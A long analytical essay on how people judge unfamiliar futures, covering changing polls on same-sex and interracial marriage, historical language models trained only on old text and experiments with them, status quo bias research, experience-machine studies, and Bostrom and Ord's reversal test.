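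Support for same-sex marriage rose too quickly for generational replacement alone to explain it. Anyone who was an adult in 1996 was at least 44 in 2022, so suppose that people who had come of age since then made up about 45% of adults. If all of them supported same-sex marriage and support among older people stayed at its 1996 level of 27%, total support would be 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.27, or about 60%, but Gallup found 71%. If a more realistic 80% of the newcomers were in favour, support in the older group must have reached about 64%, because 0.45 × 0.80 + 0.55 × 0.64 comes to 0.71. Those in the older group who were still alive in 2022 had been the younger adults of 1996, and were probably more favourable than average even then. But their support in 1996 is unlikely to have been anywhere near 64%, so many of them must have changed their minds.

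How far we should trust a panel depends on whether opinion shifted because people changed their minds or because a new generation replaced them. If people who opposed same-sex marriage in 1996 later accepted it, then by the standard of reflection that counts against their first verdict, provided they were moved by argument or by getting to know gay couples, and not just by a wish to agree with the neighbours. Replacement provides no such evidence. If everyone who objected to interracial marriage in 1958 died unpersuaded, and only people who grew up around it approve, their approval could come from better judgment or from the habit of accepting whatever one grew up with.

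People can also change their minds back. Republican support for same-sex marriage fell eighteen points in four years. Far too few new adults entered the population in that time to explain the drop, although people switching parties may account for part of it. Anyone who thinks the earlier conversions were progress needs a reason beyond the survey numbers for thinking the recent ones are not.

### The belief that people used to be better

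The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert found in 2023 that people consistently think others are less kind, honest and good than people used to be. Repeated surveys show no such decline, according to Yakura and colleagues' summary of the evidence. If people had been getting worse, their ratings of their contemporaries should have fallen over the decades, but the ratings have stayed about the same. Experiments suggest that strangers in the United States have, if anything, become more willing to cooperate since the 1950s.

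If everyone slowly became ruder, people might also come to expect less and keep rating their contemporaries as fairly kind, so steady ratings do not quite prove that conduct has stayed the same. The cooperation experiments avoid this problem because they record what people do, but a game between strangers in a laboratory covers only a small part of morality. Together, the two kinds of evidence make a large decline unlikely.

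Mastroianni and Gilbert attribute the illusion to people mostly hearing bad things about their contemporaries and forgetting the bad parts of the past faster than the rest.

The finding does not contradict the drift model, in which each generation sees its ancestors as moving steadily towards the right view. The model concerns positions on disputed issues, while Mastroianni and Gilbert asked about qualities that nearly everybody values. A person can think that her great-grandparents were wrong about race and also that they were better neighbours.

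One reader of *Value evolution* took the belief in moral decline to be about our ancestors' conduct, not their standards. Yakura and colleagues asked 240 people in the United States and Britain how much people valued being kind, honest, nice and good, and how well people lived up to their own values on these matters. On a seven-point scale, the two halves of the sample rated people of a hundred years ago 0.80 and 0.61 points higher than people today for holding these values, and 1.05 and 0.86 points higher for living up to them. The reader was partly right, since the gap is larger for conduct, but participants also thought that their ancestors cared more about being good.

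Someone who believes that people have been getting worse for a century may expect the decline to continue until 2300, and may read a neutral forecast as describing further decline. This is a guess, because participants in these studies did not read forecasts.

### Training a model that stops at a date

Polls on these matters begin in the 1930s, and they cover only the questions pollsters thought to ask. Some researchers hope to overcome both limits with historical language models, which they train only on text written before a certain date. A language model learns to predict each small piece of a text from the pieces before it. If all the text is old, the predictions should reflect what people knew and wrote at the time. Asking an ordinary chatbot to pretend it is 1930 is not a good substitute, because instructions do not reliably remove what it learned about later events.

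In an earlier attempt, *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started with two sizes of Llama 3, which Meta had trained on modern text. They trained each size further on writing from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, making eighteen models, two per century. They then taught the models to follow instructions, using conversations chosen to belong to no particular period and express no moral preference. They compared the models' values using 5,104 questions grouped under nineteen headings. A weakness of this method is that further training on medieval text does not erase what Llama 3 had already learned about later centuries. Qiu and colleagues concede that their models have only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

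They wanted AI systems to learn how values change, so that the systems would not lock in the moral mistakes of the present. One of their tests rewards a system for moving close to the values of later centuries, with more weight on centuries further ahead. They call the approach value-neutral, but the test treats later values as better because they are later. Critics said Karnofsky's essay was circular in the same way. In early results, which they describe as exploratory, the simplest way of extending past trends always did worse than some alternative, sometimes merely keeping up with current values and sometimes a more elaborate extrapolation.

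Training a model from scratch avoids starting with one that has already learned from modern text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. All of this text had to be transcribed from paper. Ordinary software for reading scanned pages makes so many errors that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from its output as from human transcriptions, though simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70%. Newer AI-based software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts into the transcriptions.

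Later knowledge also gets into the training text through misdated documents and through introductions and footnotes that modern editors add to old books. Levine and colleagues built a filter that catches some of these documents. A smaller version of talkie still correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his laws. The full version also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

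Modern influence also leaks in when the model is taught to converse. After the first stage of training, a language model only continues text, and has to learn to answer questions. Levine and colleagues began with examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. But they then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade talkie's answers, trained talkie towards the higher-graded ones, and finished with conversations between talkie and another modern model. They accept that this inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. After the grading stage, the smaller version of talkie wrote in the list format of modern web articles.

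Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. To teach it to answer questions, they used only answers built from historical documents. Each answer could contain only words from its source passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". They still used modern models to help write some of the questions and select examples.

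Luo and colleagues then asked several historical models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. For events after a model's cutoff, fewer than 1% of the answers showed real information about the event, and at most 0.1% also gave the right year. However, even for events before its cutoff, the best version of TypewriterLM gave both real information and the right year only 6.2% of the time, and talkie did so 34.5% of the time. A model that can't recall most of what it was meant to learn will also fail to reveal most of the later information that leaked into its training data. They traced two of the leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running publications that the archive had dated by their first volume.

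They also warn that social values from after 1913 may have leaked in undetected. Such a leak matters more for judging futures than a stray fact about Czechoslovakia, and it is much harder to catch. A description of the United Nations would show that a model with a 1913 cutoff had seen later text, but a tolerant answer about women's work could come from either a misdated journal or a liberal author of 1910.

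### An experiment with a model from 1930

In September 2026 Yakura and colleagues reported an experiment with 240 participants. They randomly assigned 121 to talk to talkie and 119 to talk to GPT-5.5, a current model. Before learning anything about their model, participants rated the morality of people today, twenty years ago and a hundred years ago, on the two questions about values and conduct. Participants then found out which model they had and asked it three questions, one of which they chose themselves.

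The main part was a guessing game. Participants saw an unfinished sentence about a disputed practice and had to predict whether the model would call the practice good, bad or neither, and why. They had up to three attempts at each of four sentences, with a score after each attempt. After another free conversation, they answered the rating questions again. The median session took 22 minutes.

Yakura and colleagues wrote twelve sentences from old survey questions and showed each participant four. They turned the 1936 question about married women, for example, into a sentence with one gap for a verdict and another for a reason. The sentences covered wives who take paid jobs, birth control, the death penalty, spanking, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, premarital sex, sex between people of the same sex, women in high office, police permits for guns, and schools that employ openly gay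 teachers. For each sentence, the researchers collected answers from both models beforehand and chose one per model as the target. Talkie's target answer on interracial marriage was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

These are the results for how much people valued being kind, honest, nice and good, on the seven-point scale:

| | Talked to the 1930 model | Talked to the current model |
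|---|---|---|
| **Rating of people 100 years ago, before** | 5.49 | 5.54 |
| **Rating of people 100 years ago, after** | 4.66 | 5.39 |
| **Today's rating minus the 100-year rating, before** | −0.80 | −0.61 |
| **Today's rating minus the 100-year rating, after** | 0.07 | −0.54 |
| **Average change in that difference** | 0.87 | 0.08 |

Perceived decline therefore shrank by 0.79 points more in the group that talked to the 1930 model than in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15). In the 1930-model group, it disappeared. Participants came to think worse of people in the past, while their ratings of people today hardly changed. The result for living up to one's values was similar but smaller, at 0.61 points. The share of participants who said outright that people care less about being good than they did a century ago fell from 61% to 41% in the 1930-model group and from 54% to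 50% in the other group.

The participants mostly kept their own values. Those who talked to the 1930 model were more likely to say that it had changed how they saw the past and present, but they showed little sign of reconsidering their own views. One of them wrote, "It made me wonder what we believe now that future generations will find shocking." This participant seems to have drawn the lesson of the Franklin story without hearing about Franklin. The researchers took their final measurements within minutes, so the effect may not last.

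It is also unclear what caused the effect. Talkie is smaller than GPT-5.5 and writes in a different style, and participants knew that they were talking to a model of the past. Yakura and colleagues suggest that a better control would be talkie's twin, which Levine and colleagues trained on modern web text. Participants who talked to the 1930 model also lowered their ratings of people of twenty years ago, by 0.30 points more than the others did relative to today. This is odd, because a model trained on text up to 1930 contains nothing about 2006. Yakura and colleagues think that people who revise their opinion of 1930 also adjust their opinion of the years in between. Some participants may instead have worked out what the study was about.

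The ratings were about kindness and honesty, but the twelve sentences were mostly about sex, race, punishment and the position of women, and participants pressed talkie on the same topics in the free conversations. Yakura and colleagues allow that these topics may have driven part of the change. If so, participants disliked some of the opinions they read and concluded that the people who held them cared less about being good in general. A visitor from 1930 might judge us the same way, and a panellist might judge the people of 2300 that way after reading how they raise their children. Her dislike of one practice would then affect her view of everything else in the forecast.

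### Whether anyone asked the past to judge the present

The experiment measured how people today react to a model of the past. It did not directly test how a model of the past would judge the present, but the answers that the researchers collected for the guessing game are the closest evidence it offers, because several of the twelve sentences describe practices that are now ordinary. The 1930 model and the current model gave opposing answers on ten of the twelve.

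This is weaker evidence than it may seem that people in 1930 would have rejected much of the present, because the researchers did not choose the sentences to represent moral topics in general. For the four taken from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, they chose the questions on which opinion had moved most. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the researchers restricted it to two possible verdicts. Some of the ten disagreements might otherwise have been abstentions.

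They also compared talkie's verdicts with the oldest available poll on each of the eight Gallup questions. The direction matched on five. Coin tosses would match at least five of the eight about 36% of the time, so this is hardly any evidence that talkie's verdicts reflect public opinion of its day. The abortion poll question described a specific case, but talkie's sentence did not. Leaving that question out gives five matches out of seven, and coin tosses would match at least that many about 23% of the time. The three mismatches don't show that talkie was wrong either, because the polls date from 1936 to 1969 and opinion may have changed between 1930 and the poll.

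A direct test would give a historical model an accurate description of life today and ask it to approve or reject that life as a whole. Luo and colleagues propose something similar, telling historical models about later events and seeing how they respond. The direct test would also need descriptions of bad alternatives to the present, including some that would sound pleasant in 1913. Without them, we couldn't distinguish a model that rejects everything unfamiliar from one that had detected a real fault in our way of life.

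### How well the models represent their period

The verdicts from such a test would be of little use unless the model resembled people of its time. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for measuring this resemblance. Its 866 questions are drawn from 187 English-language texts of 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels, and the correct answers nearly always come from those texts. Each question specifies a context. For example, the model must say how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as an Indian nationalist historian would have in 1922. The correct answer gives the credit to Indians. One of the wrong answers comes from a colonial report of 1882, so a model cannot answer correctly just by sounding old.

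Underwood and colleagues score models in two ways, one of which is to check whether a model assigns a higher probability to the real answer than to answers that are false or sound too modern. Talkie does best on this measure. On questions that ask for a short passage in a given voice, it ranks the real answer first 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for a model of the same design trained on modern web text, so training on old text clearly makes a difference. But none of the models scored well enough to give researchers a firm basis for studying a period through these probabilities.

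The other method lets a model write its own answer. Where many different answers could be acceptable, a modern model compares the answer in pairs with several others, some of them genuine answers from the period. Each answer's wins and losses determine its strength, and an answer of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Underwood and colleagues set the final scale so that genuine answers average 90. The best model at writing period passages and dialogue, GPT-5.6, scored 71.7, and GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4. The conversational version of talkie scored 32.9. In their tests, a ten-point lead made human readers about five percentage points more likely to prefer an answer, so a reader would choose GPT-5.6's answer over talkie's roughly 69% of the time.

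The models that write most convincingly about the past are modern ones, whose training data includes later history. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first plausible historical chatbots may come from making models more reflective, without excluding later history from their training data. Such chatbots could work well in a classroom, but they are less suitable for finding out how someone in 1900 would react to our world, because their training data also includes many accounts of how shocked such a person is supposed to be.

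According to Underwood and colleagues, the best current models exaggerate how far old writing departs from present social norms. The nineteenth-century women they write may be too pious, and their characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have. If the models' moral opinions are exaggerated too, their judgments of the present will be harsher than those of real people in the past, and will overstate how often those people would have made false rejections. Talkie and TypewriterLM may have the opposite fault if modern values have leaked into them and softened their judgments. Nobody has measured the size of either error, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

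### Single practices and whole worlds

We would have to ask even a perfect model of 1930 to judge whole worlds before we could learn much about panels from its answers. The polls and the twelve sentences cover one practice at a time, and there is no obvious way to add up the verdicts. Suppose a man in 1930 dislikes ten of twelve modern practices and likes the other two. If he counts each as one point, the total is −8. If he then learns that very few children now die of infections, and counts that as +15, he approves of our world by seven points. Someone who made the same judgments but thought the decline of religion outweighed everything else would reject it. A poll that asked about the twelve practices separately could not distinguish these two people. It also wouldn't show how the parts depend on each other. A person might accept easier divorce in a world where women earn their own living,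 and think it cruel in a world where they can't.

Old text also represents some people's opinions better than others'. More than 97% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library. Underwood and colleagues sought out books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and works published in Bombay and Tokyo, but they accept that published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites. Many of the changes that people now call moral progress helped servants, slaves, women and colonised peoples, who wrote a small share of the books. If Armstrong is right that people who used to be treated badly would have welcomed better treatment, a model trained on those books will probably make people in the past look more hostile to the present than they were.

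Polls include people who never published anything, but their averages can still obscure the views of smaller groups. Gallup reports that Black and white Americans now give nearly the same answers about interracial marriage but used to differ more. The 4% approval recorded in 1958 combines both groups' answers, so it mostly reflects the views of white Americans, the larger group.

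## Status quo bias and the reversal test

Most Americans who disapproved of interracial marriage in 1958 had grown up where it was rare, and some may have disliked it mainly because it departed from the norm. An evaluator who reacts this way could understand a forecast perfectly and still reject a good future, because almost any large change would bother her. Economists and psychologists have studied status quo bias since the 1980s, but mostly in much smaller choices than one between radically different futures.

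Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students, most of them in business school, a questionnaire about hypothetical decisions. One question asked how they would invest an inheritance from a great-uncle. Some students read that they had inherited a sum of money, which they could put into a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Others read that much of the inheritance was already invested in one of these four, and that switching would cost almost nothing. No student saw more than one version of the same question.

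Students tended to choose an option most often when it was the existing one, less often when no option was, and least often when some other option was. This order held for 46 of 66 options. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results with two equations. Suppose that a share *p* of students choose an option when none of the options already exists. Then:

- about 0.17 + 0.83*p* choose it when it is the existing option
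- about 0.83*p* choose it when another option is the existing one

Two options that would otherwise split the students evenly therefore end up at about 59% and 41%.

We can use these equations to guess how much the bias might affect a panel. A future would need about 60% support in a neutral comparison to win half the votes against the existing world, because 0.83 × 0.60 is about 0.50. Three of the twelve panellists (25%) approved of the world of 2300, which corresponds to about 30% in a neutral comparison. So if their bias were only as strong as the students', the panel would have rejected 2300 even without it. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the bias to be stronger outside the laboratory, where people have lived with an option for years and may have defended it in public. That could apply to evaluators, who have lived in the present all their lives.

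The effect also appeared when students could choose any amount on a scale. As imaginary water commissioners, they divided scarce water between a town and its farmers. They gave the town 153,000 acre-feet on average when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when he had given it 300,000. Another question concerned two office buildings, one newer and better located. Students whose firm was already in the newer building wanted a rent cut of about 22% to leave it, while those whose firm was in the older one would pay only about 10% extra to move in, with both percentages measured on the same base.

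Real customers have shown a similar pattern. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each customer chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% in each group preferred the combination they already had, and fewer than 6% preferred the other group's. Some of this may be sensible, since people with frequent power cuts have probably organised their homes around them.

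Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions with two online samples of 311 and 316 Americans. The original study needed checking because, by their calculation, it had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects as large as those it reported. They found the bias again in questions about a safety budget, an investment portfolio and a job at a college, but found little sign of it in a question about the colour of a new car. One of their explanations is that changing the colour only requires telling the dealer and has no uncertain consequences, whereas someone who changes jobs may have to move house and make new friends. If so, some of what looks like bias is a reasonable guess about difficulties that the question didn't mention. An evaluator who reads a short forecast could make a similar guess, and a fuller description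 might change her mind.

The psychologists Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and their colleagues argue that people assume, without much thought, that existing things are good and that long-standing things are better. In one experiment, participants thought better of acupuncture when they read that it was an older practice. A treatment's age can be real evidence of its quality, because a harmful treatment might have died out, but the researchers also found that people preferred the look of paintings they believed to be older. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) reports that these tendencies depend on how much a person resists change. In one American dataset, the people who favoured a long-standing practice were those who identified more strongly as Republicans. A panel's verdict on a forecast could therefore depend on how many members dislike change in general.

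### People who learn that their lives are simulated

Choices about portfolios, car colours and electricity bills are small. The experiments that come closest to a choice between whole ways of life use the experience machine, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine can give a person any experience she likes, such as writing a great novel or falling in love, while she floats in a tank and believes it is all real. Most people say they would refuse to plug in. Many philosophers concluded from this that we value contact with reality, and that hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself, must be false.

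Felipe De Brigard suspected that people rejected the experience machine because they did not want to leave the life they had. In 2010 he reported an experiment in which students imagined learning that they had always been in the machine, and then chose whether to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose to leave when they were told nothing about their real life, 50% when they would be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 13% when they would wake up in a maximum-security prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives the 13% from the prison version as the result of the whole experiment, which makes the effect look much larger than it was.

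Dan Weijers later asked 79 people Nozick's original question, and 84% refused the machine. If people cared only about reality, their starting point shouldn't matter, and if they cared only about keeping the life they know, nearly everyone who starts in the machine should stay. Comparing Weijers's 84% with the 54% who chose reality in De Brigard's study suggests that the starting point makes a difference of about 30 percentage points, although a majority chose reality in both studies. This comparison is rough because the studies used different groups of students and De Brigard had only 24 in each condition.

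Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that status quo bias remains in De Brigard's reversal but now favors staying in the machine. Someone who leaves also loses every friend she remembers, which is a good reason to hesitate. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the status quo altogether. He described a stranger called Boris who has spent half his life in the machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other for good, and either life will be very different from the participant's own. Of 82 participants, 54.5% said Boris should choose the machine.

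In his earlier *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers argued that status quo bias was the best explanation of why people refuse the machine. His later results suggest it plays a smaller role. Support for the machine was about 40 points higher in Boris's case than in Nozick's, and Weijers used intermediate versions of the story to divide up the difference. Removing distractions accounted for about 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for another 12, and dividing Boris's past equally between the machine and reality for 12 more. Choosing for someone else may also weaken attachment to one's own life, so status quo bias might explain 12 to 24 of the 40 points.

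These steps suggest asking a panel which world would be better for a stranger who will be born in 2300. Someone who reads about the group households of 2300 may imagine losing her own children, although nobody is proposing to take them away. Her attachment to her own household should influence her less when she is choosing for a stranger. Choosing for a stranger changed only 12 answers in 100 in Weijers's study, so it would probably not change the overall judgment of a future that most of the panel dislikes.

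Some participants also refused to accept the terms of the story. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who turned down Nozick's machine in Weijers's study gave reasons that contradicted the description, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Guido Löhr later found some failure of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who preferred reality and 39% of the laypeople who did. An evaluator may likewise doubt a forecast she has been told is accurate, which would be a mistake about the facts.

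Some of the reluctance to enter the machine seems to reflect what people value. Rowland noticed that Boris would be far happier in the machine, so someone could value reality and still think the extra pleasure outweighed it. He changed the story to make both lives equally happy, and 73 of the 81 participants then chose reality for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this study as badly flawed because participants couldn't say that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked participants for their reasons, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference.

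| Situation | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| **Living in reality, offered Nozick's machine** | 84% |
| **In the machine, no description of real life** | 54% |
| **In the machine, really a millionaire in Monaco** | 50% |
| **In the machine, really in prison** | 13% |
| **Choosing for Boris, machine much more enjoyable** | 45.5% |
| **Choosing for Boris, both lives equally enjoyable** | 90% |

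De Brigard has kept to his view, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he adds risk aversion as another reason people might refuse the machine. Rowland's result is hard to explain by status quo bias or risk aversion, because Boris has no single status quo and the story rules out a malfunction. The most plausible reading of all these studies is that people value reality, will give up some of it for enough happiness, and are also reluctant to leave whatever life they believe they have. A panel's rejection of an alien future could have the same mixture of causes.

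### The reversal test

An experimenter can decide at random which portfolio a student already owns, but nobody can decide at random which century an evaluator comes from. Bostrom and Ord propose a method that she can use on her own judgments. Their main example is a safe and affordable treatment that would raise everyone's intelligence. They ask only whether its consequences would be good, and leave open whether there might be other moral objections to it. The test has four steps:

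1. Someone judges that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
2. She considers whether lowering it would have good consequences.
3. If she thinks that would be bad too, she has to explain why the present level is better than those on either side.
4. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The argument relies on the low probability that the present level is best by chance. Let *V*(*x*) be how good the consequences are at level *x*. After a small change *h*, the value is approximately *V*(*x*) + *V*′(*x*)*h*, where *V*′(*x*) is the slope of the curve at *x*. If the slope is positive, a small increase makes things better, and if it is negative, a small decrease does. Small changes in both directions can be harmful only if *x* is a local optimum, a level better than those just above and below it. Most curves have few local optima. If three of a hundred possible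 levels are local optima, and the present level was set by something unrelated to its goodness, the chance that it is one of the three is 3%.

A person who opposes both increasing and decreasing something is therefore making a surprising claim, but it may still be true. Bostrom and Ord give the example of making everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people of the present height, and being taller would bring no obvious benefit, so we can reasonably leave height alone. A person can also pass the test by welcoming the opposite change. For example, the philosopher Michael Sandel objects to parents choosing their children's genes, but he seems to think it would be better if parents had even less influence over their children than they do now.

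Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to explain why neither change would be good. One is that evolution has already adjusted the parameter. Humans with a much larger or smaller heart for their body would probably have been at a disadvantage, so the heart's present size is unlikely to be an accident. They think this defence is much weaker for intelligence. Our ancestors did not need to read, and the food needed to run a larger brain is no longer scarce. Some useful combinations of genes may never have arisen. Evolution also favours traits that help people leave descendants, whether or not those traits make anyone's life go well.

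Another possible explanation is that the change would be too expensive. Americans might be better off with metric units and still be right not to switch. But people pay for a transition only once, while its benefits can last indefinitely. People also easily exaggerate the cost of a change they dislike.

Risk can also favour leaving a parameter alone, even if its current level is probably not the best. But the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities, have to exceed the possible gains. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, since the results might be better than anyone expected. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could have listed some dangers, but could not have foreseen poetry or science.

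The remaining defence is the person-affecting view that an act is good only if it benefits people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. Creating cleverer people in place of others benefits no such person. Greatly changing an existing person might even replace her with somebody else, though Bostrom and Ord observe that children change enormously as they grow up, and we don't think this is bad for them.

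### The double reversal test

These defences require judgments about drawbacks and risks, and status quo bias can affect those judgments too. Bostrom and Ord therefore add a second test, in which they imagine a poisoned water supply. The poison will slightly damage everyone's brain, and no one can remove it. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Most people would use the therapy.

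Years later, the poison is about to disappear from the water. Because the therapy is permanent, everyone will then become more intelligent than people were before the disaster. Almost nobody would say that people should add new poison to stop this. If it is good to let intelligence rise at this point, it seems that raising it by the same amount before the disaster would also have been good.

The story separates two things we usually mean by the status quo: the present level of intelligence and what will happen if nobody acts. Keeping the present level requires action both when the poison arrives and when it leaves, but the second time, doing nothing leads to enhancement. Anyone who still thinks enhancement is bad overall should want to keep the poison. Bostrom and Ord think the test already takes account of the four defences, because a person who decides against new poison has had the chance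 to consider the costs and risks of greater intelligence.

One objection is that adding poison is wrong in itself, so someone might refuse to do it and still believe the world would be better if people were less intelligent. Bostrom and Ord limit their claim to consequences partly for this reason. To keep the test fair, this person should consider whether they would be sorry if the poison happened to last another century. If so, they can consistently refuse to poison anyone.

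### A forecast in which people live 300 years

Suppose a panellist rejects a future whose only important difference from the present is that people live to 300 in good health. She expects boredom, stale marriages and rulers who never leave office. She would almost certainly also reject a future in which people die at 40, so at first sight she has failed the reversal test.

Someone who thinks that both a much longer and a much shorter life would be worse may still have a consistent view. Suppose the best length of life is 150 years, and a life gets worse with the square of its distance from 150. A life of 80 years then loses 70², or 4,900 points. A life of 300 years loses 22,500 and a life of 40 years loses 12,100, so both changes would make things worse even though 80 is far from ideal. Bostrom and Ord accept that the reversal test gives a less definite answer about very large changes, because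 a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one.

It is therefore better to begin with small changes. If she thinks living to 85 would be better than living to 80, she can consider 90, then 100, and continue until she wants to stop. Suppose she stops at 150 because she thinks careers and marriages would go stale after that. Her objection to 300 is now a specific claim about life between 150 and 300, and the forecast may contain evidence about it. If people in that future change careers every forty years and enjoy doing so, she may have been wrong about the facts.

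Someone who thinks that average lifespans of 75 and 85 would both be worse than 80 needs to explain why. The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to this position in its report *Beyond Therapy*. The council had many doubts about longer lives and wondered whether people might already live too long, but it also said that it did not regard the present average as ideal and would not favour reducing it. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council dropped the question there. Members could have replied that they objected only to very long lives, but then they should have welcomed a few more years.

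The four defences do not help this panellist much. Evolution is unlikely to have favoured the length of life that people would enjoy most. Pensions, prison sentences and inheritance would all have to change, but people would have nearly three centuries to do it. If the forecast is accurate, there is less risk than in an ordinary experiment, although the forecast might omit something important or not cover what happens after 2300. On a person-affecting view, the long lives may not count as a benefit, because many of the people who live them would not otherwise exist. But their boredom may not count as a harm either, so the view supports indifference more than rejection, unless the change would harm people alive today.

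The double reversal test can also proceed in small steps. Suppose pollution threatens to shorten every life by ten years, people prevent this with a permanent treatment, and the pollution later disappears. Lives are now ten years longer than they were before. Bostrom and Ord suggest repeating such a story for intelligence. If we repeat it for lifespan, it takes 22 rounds to get from 80 years to 300. The panellist has to find a round at which she would rather the pollution remained. If there is no such round, it is hard for her to maintain that the 300-year future has worse consequences. If she chooses round seven, when lives reach 150, she has kept her original view and can now defend it.

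### A forecast in which families no longer exist

Now suppose the forecast is that there will be no families in 2300. Trained adults will raise children in groups, and nobody will have a special tie to a parent, brother or cousin. To apply the reversal test to this world, an evaluator needs a quantity that can be raised or lowered. Bostrom and Ord claim only that the test applies to continuous parameters, and whether families exist is not continuous.

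An evaluator could apply the reversal test to a continuous parameter related to the forecast change, but the same opinion can pass or fail depending on which parameter she chooses. One option is the strength of people's obligations to their relatives. These could be stronger than they are now, as in a society where families arrange marriages and expect adult children to live at home. If she thinks that both stronger and weaker obligations would be worse, she has to explain why the present ones are about right. Another option is the share of children who grow up with a parent. Nearly all children already do, so the share can hardly increase. She can therefore think a decrease would be bad without claiming that an increase would be bad too, and the test gives no reason to suspect her of status quo bias.

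Even on a suitable scale, the end of the family is a very large change. Someone might prefer slightly weaker obligations to relatives than we have now and still be horrified by a world with none. As with the length of life, the test could reveal that someone objects to every small change, but if she favored some small change, that would not settle what she should think about the extreme.

The forecast also changes many things at once, and their value may depend on how well they fit together. Suppose one scale measures how many adults share in raising each child, and another measures how well houses and jobs suit large households. Both scales are at 5. Each point on either scale adds 0.1 to the value of the world, and each point of difference between the two subtracts 1.

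| Shared childrearing | Suitable houses and jobs | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | 5 | 1.0 |
| **6** | 5 | 0.1 |
| **4** | 5 | −0.1 |
| **6** | 6 | 1.2 |

An evaluator who considers childrearing alone will be right that sharing it more or less than we do now would make things worse. She can explain this without bias, because houses and jobs have adjusted to the way people now raise children. But she would be wrong to reject on that basis a future in which childrearing, houses and jobs had all changed together. The parts of a society often adapt to one another, so we should expect many practices to seem to be at their best level when we consider changing them one at a time. This weakens the assumption that only chance could have put us at a local optimum. It equally weakens any objection to an alien future that depends on imagining one of its practices in our own world.

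An evaluator could instead reverse the starting point, as De Brigard did with the experience machine. She imagines that nobody has ever had a family, and asks whether she would approve of a predicted future in which two adults take a newborn home, raise it largely in private and later leave it their money. If she thinks both forecasts would alarm her, she has some reason to suspect that she is reacting to change itself. But this method has the problem that Rowland identified, since any bias would now favour the world without families. She must also guess how she would think if she had grown up in a different society, and she may simply assume that she would hold her present opinions.

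### When existence is a good reason

The examples so far suggest that the reversal test has a limited range. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues on general grounds that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord believed. He thinks they need to modify it and say more clearly what burden of proof it creates, and that they overlooked a way to meet that burden.

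A narrower test would leave some rejections of alien futures unchallenged, such as the panel's rejection of people who merge their memories, because merging has no clear opposite. This wouldn't show that those rejections are correct. An evaluator whose objection falls outside the test might be as biased as one who fails it, and would need another method to find out. Clarke's position therefore gives such an evaluator an answer to someone who accuses her of bias solely because she can't pass the reversal test, but no reason to be more confident in her verdict.

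In his essay *Rescuing Conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen directly defended a preference for what exists. He argued that we have reason to keep existing valuable things even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. Suppose a college could knock down a fine old chapel and build a slightly finer one. Someone who wants to maximise beauty will knock it down, but for Cohen, part of valuing the chapel is wanting that particular chapel to survive. He accepted that other reasons can outweigh this one. He also thought this reason applies only to things that are valuable, and as a socialist he had no wish to preserve injustice.

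If Cohen is right, a person can reject changes in both directions without being biased. The old chapel will be gone whether the college replaces it with a larger building or a smaller one. This objection differs from Bostrom and Ord's four defences because it applies even if the chapel isn't the best size and replacing it is neither costly nor risky. It might also answer the double reversal test, which assumes that two histories with the same eventual consequences are equally good. Someone who agrees with Cohen can care both about what people end up with and about whether a change destroys something valuable they already have.

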